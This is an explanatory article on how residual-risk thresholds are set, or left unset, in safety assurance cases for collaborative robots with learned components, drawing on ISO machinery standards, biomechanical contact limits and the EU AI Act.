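# Residual-risk thresholds in assurance cases for AI systems that learn and work with people

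## What is a residual-risk threshold, and what does it do in an assurance case?

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a required property in a given context. When the property is safety, engineers call it a safety case. Because every machine carries some risk, a safety case can show only that the residual risk, meaning the risk left once protective measures are in place, is low enough. A residual-risk threshold defines "low enough" as a stated level of risk above which nobody may use the system.

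There is no agreed residual-risk threshold for collaborative AI systems, which have learned components and work with a person on a shared task. The field's founding papers concern a robot and a person in the same physical space.

*Safety aspects* (ISO/IEC, 2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The probability depends on how much people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and whether people can avoid or limit the harm. For example, a circular saw in a locked shed is a hazard, but the risk is close to nil until someone switches it on and reaches across the blade.

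Residual risk is the risk that remains after protective measures such as guards, emergency stops and training. The draft revision of ISO 12100, the general standard for machine safety (ISO, 2025), distinguishes the risk that remains after the designer's measures from the smaller risk that remains after the user has added further ones. For a robot, the first is the risk as it leaves the supplier and the second is the risk on a factory floor with trained staff, so anyone who quotes a residual risk needs to say which they mean.

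ISO/IEC's guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Anyone who calls a machine safe has therefore assumed some level of tolerable risk, whether or not it is written down. The guide advises caution with the word, recommending "protective helmet" over "safety helmet".

### The sorting cell

*Towards Risk Modeling for Collaborative AI* (Camilli, Felderer and colleagues, 2021) explains its approach with an example from a 2019 article by Giusti and colleagues. A robot arm must pick objects of different shapes and colours off a conveyor belt and put each one in the right bucket. A classifier learns the sorting rule from a human operator's demonstrations, without anyone programming it, and the operator uses gestures to correct the arm when it makes a mistake.

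Adigun, Camilli and colleagues (2021) develop the example further in *Collaborative AI Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks*, using a demonstration cell at Fraunhofer Italia, an applied research institute in Bolzano. The classifier learns during operation, so the arm may behave differently on Friday than it did on Monday. The cell also has a second learned component, a neural network that finds moving objects and the operator's hands in camera images and sends its output to the controller that brakes the arm. *CAIS-DMA* (2023) describes a related robot, CORAL, which has its arm above the belt and a colour camera over it. Its software tracks the operator's skeleton and uses the person's body movements to label each object.

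The main protective measure is speed and separation monitoring. While the arm moves, the controller checks the distance between human and robot against a safety zone around the arm, and the zone grows as the arm speeds up. Camilli and colleagues point out that fast motion can make the zone so large that it interferes with the human and robot working together.

Harm can start in either learned component. A badly trained classifier may send the arm somewhere the operator does not expect. If the vision component misses a hand, the controller won't brake for it. Adigun and colleagues produced a dangerous situation in simulation by raising the belt speed from 0.1 to 0.5 metres per second. The arm moved faster and its safety zone widened. The arm and the objects were no longer synchronised, and the last object fell off the end of the belt. Meanwhile, the operator's left hand was very close to the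 arm and partly outside the camera's view.

### Claim, argument and evidence

Safety cases entered the British nuclear industry in 1965, in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) connects them to a change in the style of regulation. The regulator set goals and left developers and operators to show how they met them, instead of prescribing the means. Offshore oil, the railways and most recently high-rise housing adopted the approach after disasters of their own. Critics say there is no robust evidence that it works, and the review that followed the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 showed how a safety case can become a paperwork exercise. Goal-based regulation depends heavily on how the goal is defined, because developers choose the means. If the goal is "acceptably safe" and nobody says what is acceptable,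 developers also choose the standard they have to meet.

The parts of a case are easiest to see with a single hazard. Suppose the hazard is the moving arm, and the harm is a hand injury that needs medical treatment. All rates and limits given for the cell from here on are illustrative, not measured.

The claim might read: with this software version, these tasks and trained adult operators, the arm causes at most one such injury per 100,000 hours of shared work. The argument explains why the evidence bears on the claim. Here it could run that an injury requires a hand in the arm's path, a vision component that misses it, and an arm that strikes before the person can pull away. The injury rate is then a product:

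injuries per hour = reaches per hour × share of hands missed × share of missed hands that end in injury

The value of each term comes from evidence. Work logs show 60 reaches an hour, tests of the vision component show that it misses one hand in 2,000, and simulations and braking measurements suggest that one missed hand in 5,000 leads to an injury. Multiplying these rates gives 0.000006 injuries per hour, or 0.6 per 100,000 hours, so the claim holds, but only under assumptions that the case has to state. One is that the arm always brakes in time for a hand the vision component has seen. Another is that the hands in the tests, including any gloves, looked like the hands at the belt.

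Without the limit of one injury per 100,000 hours, the multiplication would still give 0.6, but nobody could say whether 0.6 was a reason to start the cell or to scrap it.

*Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), from the SCSC, a British professional network for safety-critical systems, adopts the international standard's definition of a claim as a true-or-false statement about limits on the values of an unambiguously defined property. "The cell is acceptably safe" does not meet this definition until someone states the limit. The guidance also says a case should state the acceptability criteria and their justification, the system's actual performance, and how the two compare. The case should do the same for confidence, meaning how strongly the evidence supports the claim. For robots and other AI with a body, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) likewise includes acceptable-risk criteria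 in the top-level claim, along with the model version and the operating domain.

Adigun and colleagues derive their assurance cases from a model of goals and risks, and the risk limit belongs one step below the top claim. In the sorting cell, one goal is that human and robot do not come into contact, and one event that threatens it is insufficient distance between them. The claim that a goal is achieved follows from a lower claim that the risk of the negative events is acceptable in the given situation, and simulation supplies the evidence for that lower claim. Every claim above it therefore depends on what level of risk counts as acceptable.

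Neither paper sets the threshold level. Camilli and colleagues describe a process that mitigates known risks "below a defined threshold" but do not define one. Adigun and colleagues list risk adequacy criteria for learned components among the field's open problems. Papers that set out a research programme can reasonably leave the number to the people who apply the method, but those people cannot finish an assurance case without it.

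### Three numbers called a threshold

The missing level is easy to overlook because many other numbers in the sorting cell are also called thresholds. For example, Camilli and colleagues check the human-robot distance against "a given threshold x", which is a limit on distance rather than on harm.

| Term | What it limits | In the sorting cell (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|
| Event condition | A measurable sign that something has gone wrong | Distance between hand and arm falls below x |
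| Performance target | The error rate of one component | The vision component misses at most 1 hand in 1,000 |
| Residual-risk threshold | Harm to people for a given exposure | At most 1 injury needing treatment per 100,000 hours of shared work |

A cell can run without triggering the event condition and still injure people more often than the threshold allows. Suppose that in months of trials no hand comes closer to the arm than x. The objects on the belt are metal castings, and one falls off the end every 400 hours, as in the simulation. If one fall in a hundred breaks a toe, that is one injury every 40,000 hours, or 2.5 per 100,000 hours, well above the threshold. A distance check would not detect these injuries, because the arm is nowhere near the operator.

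An event can also meet the event condition without causing harm. A hand may enter the safety zone twenty times a day and the arm may stop every time, so every entry meets the condition but none does any harm. A count of breaches is useful as a warning, but converting it into a risk also requires knowing how often a breach ends in an injury.

The performance target also fails when exposure changes. An engineer can work backwards from a limit on harm to a miss rate, but the resulting target is valid only for the exposure used in the calculation. The vision component misses one hand in 2,000, half the rate its target allows. At 60 reaches an hour, this gave 0.6 injuries per 100,000 hours. If the factory speeds up the belt and the operator reaches in 200 times an hour, the same miss rate gives 2 injuries per 100,000 hours, double the threshold. Even this figure is probably too low, because it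 assumes that a person can dodge a faster arm as easily as a slow one.

CORAL also has a "confidence threshold" on its classifier's estimated probabilities, which *Green Resilience of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), a dissertation on robots of this kind, describes. If the highest probability meets the threshold, the arm sorts the object alone. Otherwise, a human takes over. Lowering the threshold could well change the risk, because the arm would then act alone on objects classified with less confidence. But the threshold is a machine setting, and the resulting risk is a separate quantity that somebody has to estimate.

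Engineers use event conditions and performance targets because they are practical to measure. A simulator can check every run for a distance breach, and a test set yields a miss rate in an afternoon, whereas injuries should be too rare to count. Both kinds of number belong in a safety case as evidence, but it is a mistake to treat a passed test as the conclusion.

### One hazard and the whole cell

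So far the limit has applied sometimes to the moving arm and sometimes to everything in the cell, and this choice can decide whether the cell meets the limit. Suppose the factory fits a lip to the end of the belt and returns to the slower speed. The illustrative risks, in injuries needing treatment per 100,000 hours, are now 0.6 from the moving arm, 0.5 from fingers caught between gripper and belt, and 0.4 from falling objects. Each is below the limit of one, but together they give an overall residual risk of 1.5, which is the risk to the operator who stands there all day.

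If a limit applies only to single hazards, a developer can also meet it without reducing the total risk, by splitting one hazard into several. For example, if the developer lists "arm strikes left hand" and "arm strikes right hand" separately, each gets about half the risk, and with enough splitting any system would pass.

The three figures can be added in this example because they all count the same kind of injury and all of them are rare. If one hazard causes bruises and another causes amputations, someone has to decide how many bruises are as bad as one amputation, or set a separate limit for each severity. Reducing one risk can also increase another, and ISO/IEC's guide warns against creating an intolerable risk this way. In the cell, for example, a harder emergency stop protects the hand but may shake a casting loose from the gripper. Someone who re-estimates only the hazard they set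 out to fix will miss the new risk.

The EU's AI Act distinguishes the residual risk associated with each hazard from the overall residual risk of a high-risk system. Its provision on risk management, in the European Commission's *Article 9*, requires measures that make both acceptable.

### Acceptable and tolerable

Some authorities, but not all, use "acceptable risk" and "tolerable risk" interchangeably. ISO/IEC Guide 51 treats them as synonyms for a level of risk "accepted in a given context based on the current values of society". The draft of ISO 12100 adds a third synonym, "adequately reduced risk".

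Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), sorts risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable ones. Its *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) defines a tolerable risk as one that society as a whole is willing to live with to secure certain benefits, confident that the risk is worth taking and properly controlled. Some people may still object to such a risk or accept it only with reservations. In June 2025 HSE announced that it was republishing this framework as web pages and did not intend to change the principles.

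The British distinction is more useful for a robot cell. The operator risks a broken finger while the factory owner gets most of the benefit of the faster belt, so it helps to use a word, "tolerable", that at least leads people to ask what the risk is for. The distinction also places the residual-risk threshold more exactly, at HSE's line between unacceptable and tolerable risk. A cell whose risk falls below that line may run, but HSE still expects further measures until their cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk they remove.

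The 2025 draft of ISO 12100 ties the word "tolerable" less closely to any level of risk. In ISO/IEC's guide, risk evaluation compares the risk with a limit, to determine whether the tolerable risk has been exceeded. In the draft, it determines whether further risk reduction is required. A note adds that tolerable risk usually refers to the point where further feasible measures or spending would not significantly reduce the risk. On that reading, the sorting cell passes when its designers have no worthwhile improvements left to make, whatever the injury rate is.

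France has objected that, without a clear link to residual risk, the draft's definition of tolerable risk is "too vague and subjective", and that manufacturers could take it as permission to leave in place risks they could have reduced (slides, *ISO 12100 evolution and conflict with regulation*, 2026). The wording may still change, because *ISO/DIS 12100 Safety of machinery* (2026), a notice from the German standards body DIN, lists a newer draft that was open for public comment until 14 September 2026.

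## Which limits do collaborative robots already meet, and why do they not cover learning?

Robot builders already work to numerical limits, although none is a residual-risk threshold. Safety standards limit how close a moving arm may come to a person, how hard it may press or strike, and how often its safety functions may fail. The main one, ISO 10218, covers industrial robots. Part 1 is for manufacturers and Part 2 is for integrators, the firms that build a robot into a workplace.

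*Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 with the 2011 edition. The old edition named the ways a person could work beside a moving robot but gave few details. ISO published those details in 2016 in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, which was only advisory. Part 2 of the new edition includes most of that specification. The new edition also drops the term "collaborative robot" and refers to collaborative applications, because the risk depends on the tool, the workpieces and the task as well as on the arm.

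### How close the arm may come

Speed and separation monitoring, the sorting cell's main protective measure, should stop the arm before anyone can touch it. The arm must therefore stay further from a person than the distance the two of them could close while it brakes. ISO/TS 15066 calls this the protective separation distance, and *Safe physical HRI* (2019) gives its formula:

S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

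- S_h is the distance the person covers while the robot reacts and brakes. If nothing measures the person's speed, engineers assume 1.6 metres per second, a walking pace.
- S_r is the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake.
- S_s is the distance it covers while braking.
- C is the intrusion distance, meaning how far a part of the body can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it.
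- Z_d and Z_r are the uncertainties in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose that the sorting arm moves towards the operator at 1 metre per second (an illustrative speed). The other values come from *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026), which uses a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, a deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared, a walking person and a fixed margin of 0.25 metres. The margin stands in here for the last three terms. Braking takes 0.4 seconds, so the person walks for 0.55 seconds before the arm stops and covers 0.88 metres. The arm travels 0.15 metres before braking and 0.20 metres during it. With the margin, the total is 1.48 metres. If the arm moves at half the speed, the total falls to 0.94 metres.

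The person's own movement makes up most of the distance, accounting for 0.85 of 1.17 metres in *Safe physical HRI*. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) gives a distance of only 0.236 metres for a robot that reacts in 4 milliseconds and stops in 100, before adding the intrusion distance and the uncertainty in the person's position. That figure looks optimistic because it combines a top speed of 5 metres per second with a stopping distance of 50 millimetres, whereas an arm that brakes evenly from that speed in 100 milliseconds travels 250 millimetres.

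The formula is now in a normative annex of ISO 10218-2, so integrators who follow the standard have to use it. If the inputs are right and the arm always keeps the distance, it never touches anyone. But the formula has no term for how often the inputs are wrong. Z_d allows for a hand that is a few centimetres from where the camera places it, but not for a hand the camera has not detected, because the controller then has no measured position from which to calculate a distance to compare with S_p.

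### How hard it may press or strike

Another method, power and force limiting, permits contact but caps its force and pressure. ISO/TS 15066 lists limits for 29 points on the body and distinguishes pinching, where the body part cannot escape, from impact, where it can recoil. The 2025 edition keeps the values in an informative annex, which is not binding in itself, but the binding text refers to the annex and now requires integrators to measure contact forces and pressures.

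These limits are based on the onset of pain. German recommendations from 2011 were more lenient. They ruled out bleeding wounds, fractures and other lasting damage to the skeleton, and took their values from a literature review. *Kollaborierende Roboter* (Muttray, Melia and colleagues, 2014) reports measurements made at the University of Mainz on 100 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 worked in the metal industry. A probe pressed on each of 29 points with steadily rising force until the volunteer felt pain, and a film on the probe recorded the pressure. The team repeated the measurements in three rounds.

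At the chewing muscle, the median volunteer felt pain at 15 newtons, roughly the weight of a 1.5-kilogram bag, and the 10th to 90th percentile range was 9 to 26 newtons. At the tip of the index finger, the median was 58 newtons and the same percentile range was 35 to 102. The measurements left 16 small bruises in 12,047 trials, about one in 750. Muttray and colleagues concluded that the onset of pain is a safe limit for pinching in healthy people, but that the result does not readily apply to people who are ill.

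According to Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022), in *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, the specification's pressure limits for pinching by narrow parts use the 75th percentile, at which three in four people already feel pain. Someone had to choose that percentile, because measurement alone can't determine how many people it is acceptable to hurt. The choice may be reasonable for contacts that should be rare.

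Behrens and colleagues also point out that most of the other limits in ISO/TS 15066 are preliminary, because they come from unverified literature data. They tested 112 volunteers at 28 points, using a probe for pinching and a pendulum for impact, and proposed new limits at the same percentile for a workforce that is 70% male. A selection:

| Body part | Pinching, force (N) | Pinching, pressure (N/cm²) | Impact, force (N) | Impact, pressure (N/cm²) |
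|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temple | 60 | 50 | 90 | 70 |
| Abdominal muscle | 60 | 50 | 90 | 60 |
| Palm | 150 | 60 | 330 | 280 |
| Index fingertip | 150 | 70 | 390 | 240 |
| Back of the hand | 150 | 170 | 250 | 470 |

The limits depend a good deal on the makeup of the workforce. For the palm, the same model gives a pinching limit of about 107 newtons if all the workers are women, compared with 150 in the table.

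The measurements are in dispute. Behrens and colleagues tested eleven people with the Mainz set-up, and the Mainz pressures averaged 2.8 times theirs. For the abdomen, the Mainz study reported a pressure of 335 newtons per square centimetre but a force of only 36 newtons. With soft tissue and a probe that transmits force over at least one square centimetre, the force should have been nearer 335 newtons. Eleven people is a small group, but *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* also found that pain began below the specification's limits. In *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, a trial of impacts with 37 volunteers, the results differed considerably from those of earlier studies because each study had used different contact conditions.

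These findings suggest some of the limits are too high. Behrens and colleagues also give a reason to think pain is too strict a criterion. In early studies, bruising and swelling began at about three times the load at which pain began. If the purpose is to prevent injury, limits based on pain make robots slower than they need to be.

Even so, the contact limits are a good model of a justified threshold. They specify a harm, a population and a percentile, and other researchers can repeat the experiment and dispute the result, as they have done. But the limits do not restrict how often contact occurs. An arm that pinches the operator's palm at 140 newtons stays within the proposed force limit whether it does so twice a shift or once in ten years. Muttray and colleagues note that ISO 10218 requires integrators to make contact as unlikely as possible, but that requirement sets no limit on frequency.

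### How often a safety function may fail

The remaining limits apply to how often failures occur. A safety function is something the control system does to keep risk down, such as braking the arm when someone comes too close. A dangerous failure prevents the safety function from doing this. Two standards for machine controls grade safety functions by the average frequency of dangerous failures. ISO 13849 uses performance levels (PL) from a to e, and IEC 62061 uses safety integrity levels (SIL).

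| PL | SIL | Dangerous failures per hour | Per 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | none | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 10 |
| b | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 0.3 to 1 |
| c | 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| d | 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| e | 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.001 to 0.01 |

In 2011, ISO 10218 set PL d or SIL 2 as the general requirement for all robots. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition divides robots into two classes. A Class I robot has a moving mass of at most 10 kilograms, exerts at most 50 newtons and moves at no more than 250 millimetres per second. It needs only PL b or SIL 1, which makes small robots cheaper to equip. Every other robot is in Class II and still needs PL d and SIL 2.

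The last column of the table gives rates of dangerous failure, which differ from injury rates such as the sorting cell's illustrative threshold of one injury per 100,000 hours, although both have the same form. If the braking function fails while the operator is away from the cell, the failure counts even though nobody is hurt. A falling casting can also break a toe while every safety function works.

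A reliability level indirectly reflects a judgement about tolerable risk. In the process industries, engineers often choose a safety integrity level (SIL) by estimating the risk without the safety function and comparing it with the tolerable risk. Each step up the SIL scale corresponds to a further tenfold reduction in risk. ISO 10218 sets the level in advance for each class of robot, so an integrator can comply without knowing what tolerable risk the level is based on.

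### When nothing has broken

Suppose the operator puts on grey gloves and reaches across a grey belt. The camera delivers a sharp image and the processor executes every instruction correctly, but the network does not detect the hand. No part has failed, because the missed detection results from how the network was trained.

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes three documents used in the car industry. ISO 26262 deals with random hardware faults and with systematic faults, such as design mistakes. ISO 21448 deals with what the industry calls functional insufficiencies, where a system with complex sensors is not good enough for the situation it meets. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI and works together with both.

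In the sorting cell, the reliability bands cannot show whether the operator is safe enough, whether or not a missed hand counts as a dangerous failure. At the illustrative rates of 60 reaches an hour and one missed hand in 2,000, the network misses a hand 0.03 times an hour. If each miss counted as a dangerous failure, the cell would exceed PL d's maximum failure rate by a factor of 30,000. Yet the injury rate calculated from the same figures was 0.6 per 100,000 hours, which is below the cell's threshold, because few misses end in an injury. If no miss counts, because nothing broke, the camera and controller could meet the PL d failure rate however many hands the network misses.

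Functional-safety standards use failure rates, but they also prescribe development methods to keep out systematic faults. These methods work best when engineers can trace a requirement to a piece of the design and check it. Engineers can't do this for "detect every hand" in a neural network, because no line of code corresponds to that requirement. *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* (Wolny, Vock and colleagues, 2025) makes a more general point. Its four writers, two of them from Germany's federal institute for occupational safety, note that existing machinery standards give specific guidance for conventional deterministic systems and may not fully address AI.

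The sorting classifier falls outside these limits for a different reason. It is not part of any safety function, so no performance level applies to it, even though it helps determine where the arm moves next and whether the operator expects that movement.

### The open issues of 2021

Adigun and colleagues listed five open issues in 2021, beginning with risk assessment. They wrote that "risk adequacy criteria for ML components is an open area", and the robot standards of the time did not describe how to deal with machine learning. They also cite findings that neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that a set of tests activates, does little to reveal real-world problems, although some researchers had proposed it as a sign that testing was sufficient.

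The other issues concern how to interpret the tests. Researchers could fool networks with artificial inputs, but many of these inputs could never occur at a real belt, so it was hard to draw conclusions from them. Nobody had a systematic way to link a learned component's mistakes to faults of the whole system, which made it hard to define acceptable behaviour. Operators differ, and their reliance on the machine can change over time. Engineers also lacked methods for identifying which features of a scene had caused a network's errors.

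The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 does not appear to have closed any of these gaps. It adds requirements for cybersecurity, checks on software settings and measurement of contact forces, but none of the changes that Hartmann and colleagues describe concerns machine learning. It also leaves the whole method of risk assessment to ISO 12100, whose draft revision gives no figure for how much risk may remain.

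Guidance specific to AI has made more progress. ISO/IEC's technical report TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), covers AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and the use of AI to develop safety functions. It describes risk factors and methods for each but sets no requirements.

Its successor, TS 22440, will set them. DIN's notice for the first part, *Artificial intelligence*, lists requirements on terminology, risk factors, methods and architectures for the same three uses. BSI, the British standards body, says the document also includes details specific to machine learning. The part with worked examples was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*.

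This is progress on the first issue, since engineers now have a shared account of where learning can enter a safety function. However, the published scopes of TR 5469 and TS 22440 do not mention an acceptable level of residual risk. Wolny and colleagues add that neither document considers safety cases, the natural place to state that level. Safety cases are rare in machine building, and in 2025 Wolny and colleagues knew of no detailed example for AI in machinery.

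### A safety layer that does not learn

Many engineers would reply that none of this matters if the learned parts don't control safety functions. The arm can learn any behavior as long as a conventional layer, with no learning in it, stops the arm or limits its force. The classifier's errors then won't hurt anyone, and the familiar limits apply to the conventional layer. Both TR 5469 and TS 22440 include this arrangement.

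The argument is sound when the layer has its own conventional sensors and covers every way in which the learned parts could cause harm. A light curtain, a row of beams that stops the machine when something breaks one, meets the first condition because it doesn't need to recognize a hand. A force limit built into the arm works without detecting the person. In the sorting cell, a Class I arm could push with at most 50 newtons against a hand that the network had missed, well below the 150-newton limit that Behrens and colleagues propose for pinching the palm or the fingertip.

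The light curtain would make the cell safe, but it would end the collaboration. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) sets the curtain's distance from the arm as the person's speed multiplied by the total stopping time, plus a term for how far a hand can get through before a beam breaks. With the earlier stopping time of 0.55 seconds, a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second and a curtain that detects objects 30 millimetres wide, that distance is about a metre. An operator who reaches to the belt 60 times an hour would stop the arm each time.

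Factories therefore have a strong incentive to measure where the person is and let the arm keep moving. In a 15,000-second simulation by Parma and colleagues, an arm with a standard separation filter averaged 15% of its planned speed and completed 41 laps of its task. With a filter that also used the person's acceleration to predict the smallest distance between person and arm, it completed 994 laps but strayed further from its path. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024) describes formal methods that let a robot continue with a person about 0.2 metres away, assuming the person's pose is measured continuously.

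That assumption can bring learning back into the safety layer. The filter that Parma and colleagues built follows fixed mathematical rules, but in their experiments the person's position came from camera software that locates 18 points on the body, and such software is usually a trained neural network. They sensibly added a radar-camera sensor to check the operator's position, but it helps with a missed hand only if it can detect hands and does not miss the same ones. In the sorting cell, the learned vision component feeds the brake controller directly, with no separate safety layer. The EU's new machinery law provides for outside assessment of certain safety components that keep learning in use.

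The layer also depends on the robot's ability to stop. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* places a conventional light curtain and safety controller around a walking robot. The paper uses components capable of PL e and SIL 3 but does not claim that level for the complete system, because nobody has certified the robot's own stopping chain. A humanoid falls over if it cuts the power to its joints, so its stopping time depends on its balancing software and on where it is in its stride. It may also be walking towards the curtain when it has to stop. An arm bolted to a bench is much easier to stop, so this problem matters little for the sorting cell.

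The layer also does not cover some kinds of harm. The 50-newton limit protects a hand from a blunt gripper, but if the arm presses half a square centimetre of a casting's edge against a fingertip with that force, the pressure is 100 newtons per square centimetre, above the proposed limit of 70. The classifier's choice of object therefore affects the injury even when the force limit works perfectly. If the classifier takes too long to recognise a casting, the arm may also leave it on the belt until it falls off the end, and neither the light curtain nor the force limit protects the operator's foot from it.

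## Why do AI laws and standards leave the acceptable level open?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes close to requiring a residual-risk threshold. Its Article 9 applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, which include software that marks exams or scores applicants for credit, and some safety components of products. A provider is the company or public body that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The provider must identify risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and reduce them until the residual risk of each hazard and the overall residual risk are "judged to be acceptable".

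That wording sets no level and does not specify who judges whether the risk is acceptable, although in practice the provider judges first. Article 9 also requires providers to test their systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" defined beforehand. But providers choose these themselves too, and they can be performance targets for a component.

### How far a provider must go

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". In *Reasonableness and other principles for deciding how much risk management is enough*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) called this criterion unworkable, especially if read narrowly. They preferred amendments from the European Parliament, which introduced reasonableness and cost-benefit analysis and were more open about the value judgements involved.

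The final Act only partly follows those amendments. Providers have to look only for known and "reasonably foreseeable" risks, but the Act omits the Parliament's reasonableness test for residual risk. Article 9(5) instead requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible", and it does not define "acceptable".

Lawyers disagree about what test this wording implies. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, reads it as a duty to make risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Under this test, which HSE uses, a provider can leave out a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. Others read Article 9 as an ordinary cost-benefit test, under which a provider can stop once the next measure would cost more than the harm it would prevent.

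The choice of test can change the design of the sorting cell. Suppose a second camera would cut the overall residual risk from 1.5 to 1.2 injuries per 100,000 hours. It would prevent 0.15 injuries over a working life of 50,000 hours. If the maker values an injury at €20,000, the benefit is €3,000, and the camera costs €9,000 (all figures illustrative). A cost-benefit test lets the maker leave the camera out. The maker probably has to fit it under ALARP, unless a ratio of three to one counts as gross disproportion. An "as far as possible" test requires the camera whatever its price.

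All three tests compare the cost of a measure with the improvement it brings, and none depends directly on the starting level of risk. If the cell caused 15 injuries per 100,000 hours and the camera reduced that to 14.7, the costs and benefits would be the same as before. A cell could therefore pass a cost-benefit test at a very high injury rate if every further improvement was expensive.

HSE's line between unacceptable and tolerable risk avoids this problem, because it applies whatever the benefits. Teichmann treats the AI Act's list of prohibited practices as the equivalent, but the list bans particular uses of AI, such as social scoring, rather than levels of risk, so it would not cover a sorting cell that broke a finger every week. Teichmann also argues that nobody should deploy a system whose risk remains unacceptable after state-of-the-art measures, but someone still has to decide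 what is unacceptable.

The "state of the art" is the technical practice that a field generally accepts at a given time. The Act ties providers' duties to it, and Teichmann concludes that the acceptable residual risk must shrink as technology improves. If robot makers commonly adopt a camera that misses half as many hands, last year's acceptable risk may no longer be acceptable. But Teichmann also notes that where nobody yet knows how to reduce a risk further, a provider might argue that it is acceptable until someone does. A new type of machine with a high injury rate could then be considered acceptable because every competitor's machine also has a high injury rate.

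### What the standards add

The main general frameworks for AI risk do not yet contain metrics or acceptable levels. Teichmann expects standards bodies and regulators to work these out over time.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework defines risk tolerance as an organisation's readiness to bear risk to achieve its objectives. This definition suits a company that risks its own money better than one that risks injury to an operator. NIST does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate. It expects tolerance to depend on the application and to reflect the norms of organisations, industries, communities and policymakers. Where no established guidelines exist, it expects organisations to define a reasonable tolerance themselves. The framework does, however, call for a halt when severe harm is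 already occurring or catastrophic risks are present.

The draft standard prEN 18228, *AI Risk Management* (2026), requires providers to set objective criteria for when they will accept a risk, but it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". It comes from CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies that are writing standards for the AI Act. The draft covers risks to people, not risks to organisations themselves.

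Clause 4.4 covers these criteria. It gives general requirements, then a process for setting and updating the criteria for residual risk and a separate process for overall residual risk. A clause on management responsibilities adds a policy for establishing the criteria. Annex D, a single page, covers the objective evidence behind them. Annex C covers fundamental rights, including how legal protection varies and how to set criteria for interference with a right. Both annexes are informative, so their guidance does not bind the provider.

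The draft's definitions leave room for the provider's judgement. Its definition of acceptable risk is the one in ISO/IEC Guide 51, so a provider has to judge what society accepts. According to a note, consultation is useful for this, particularly with people the system may affect. Under another note, severity need not be a number, so a provider could grade injuries as minor, serious or fatal.

An objective criterion lets someone else check whether a system meets it, but the level it sets may still be wrong. For example, "at most one injury per 100,000 hours" and "at most ten injuries per 100,000 hours" are equally objective.

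The European draft's position on risk levels matches that of ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, almost word for word. The scope of that standard, ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), has "manufacturers" where the draft has "providers". This precedent shows that a whole industry can work with criteria that manufacturers set for themselves. However, the patient who bears the risk of a medical device usually also gets the benefit. In the sorting cell, the risk and the benefit fall mostly to different people, which makes them harder to weigh against each other.

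The European standard is still a draft. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) reported that the drafters finished the draft in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before the public enquiry, when national standards bodies vote and comment. According to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia (2026), a 12-week ballot opened on 7 May 2026. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) scheduled the German public enquiry for 11 September to 11 November. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry, *AI Risk Management*, gives 30 March 2027 as the publication date.

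A comment asking for risk levels might not change the first edition of an AI standard. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary shortcut. If the enquiry result is positive, the standards bodies skip the final vote and deal with comments in the next version.

The standard is voluntary, but if the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal, authorities will presume that a system built to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A provider could then choose its own acceptable level of residual risk, document it as the standard requires, and benefit from that presumption.

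### What applies to the sorting cell

Article 9 of the AI Act will not apply directly to AI in machinery. An annex to the Act lists product laws in two sections. For products in Section A, the Act's high-risk requirements apply alongside the product law. For products in Section B, only a few of the Act's provisions apply, and these do not include Article 9. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved the Machinery Regulation, the EU's new safety law for machines, from Section A to Section B.

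The requirements are meant to return through delegated acts, which are rules the Commission makes under powers that legislation gives it. The Commission must use these acts to add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. The acts must reflect the relevant parts of the AI Act, including the section that contains Article 9, and must apply by 2 August 2028. The Commission could perhaps use them to set an acceptable risk level for machines, but its mandate doesn't require one, and the AI Act has no level for it to copy.

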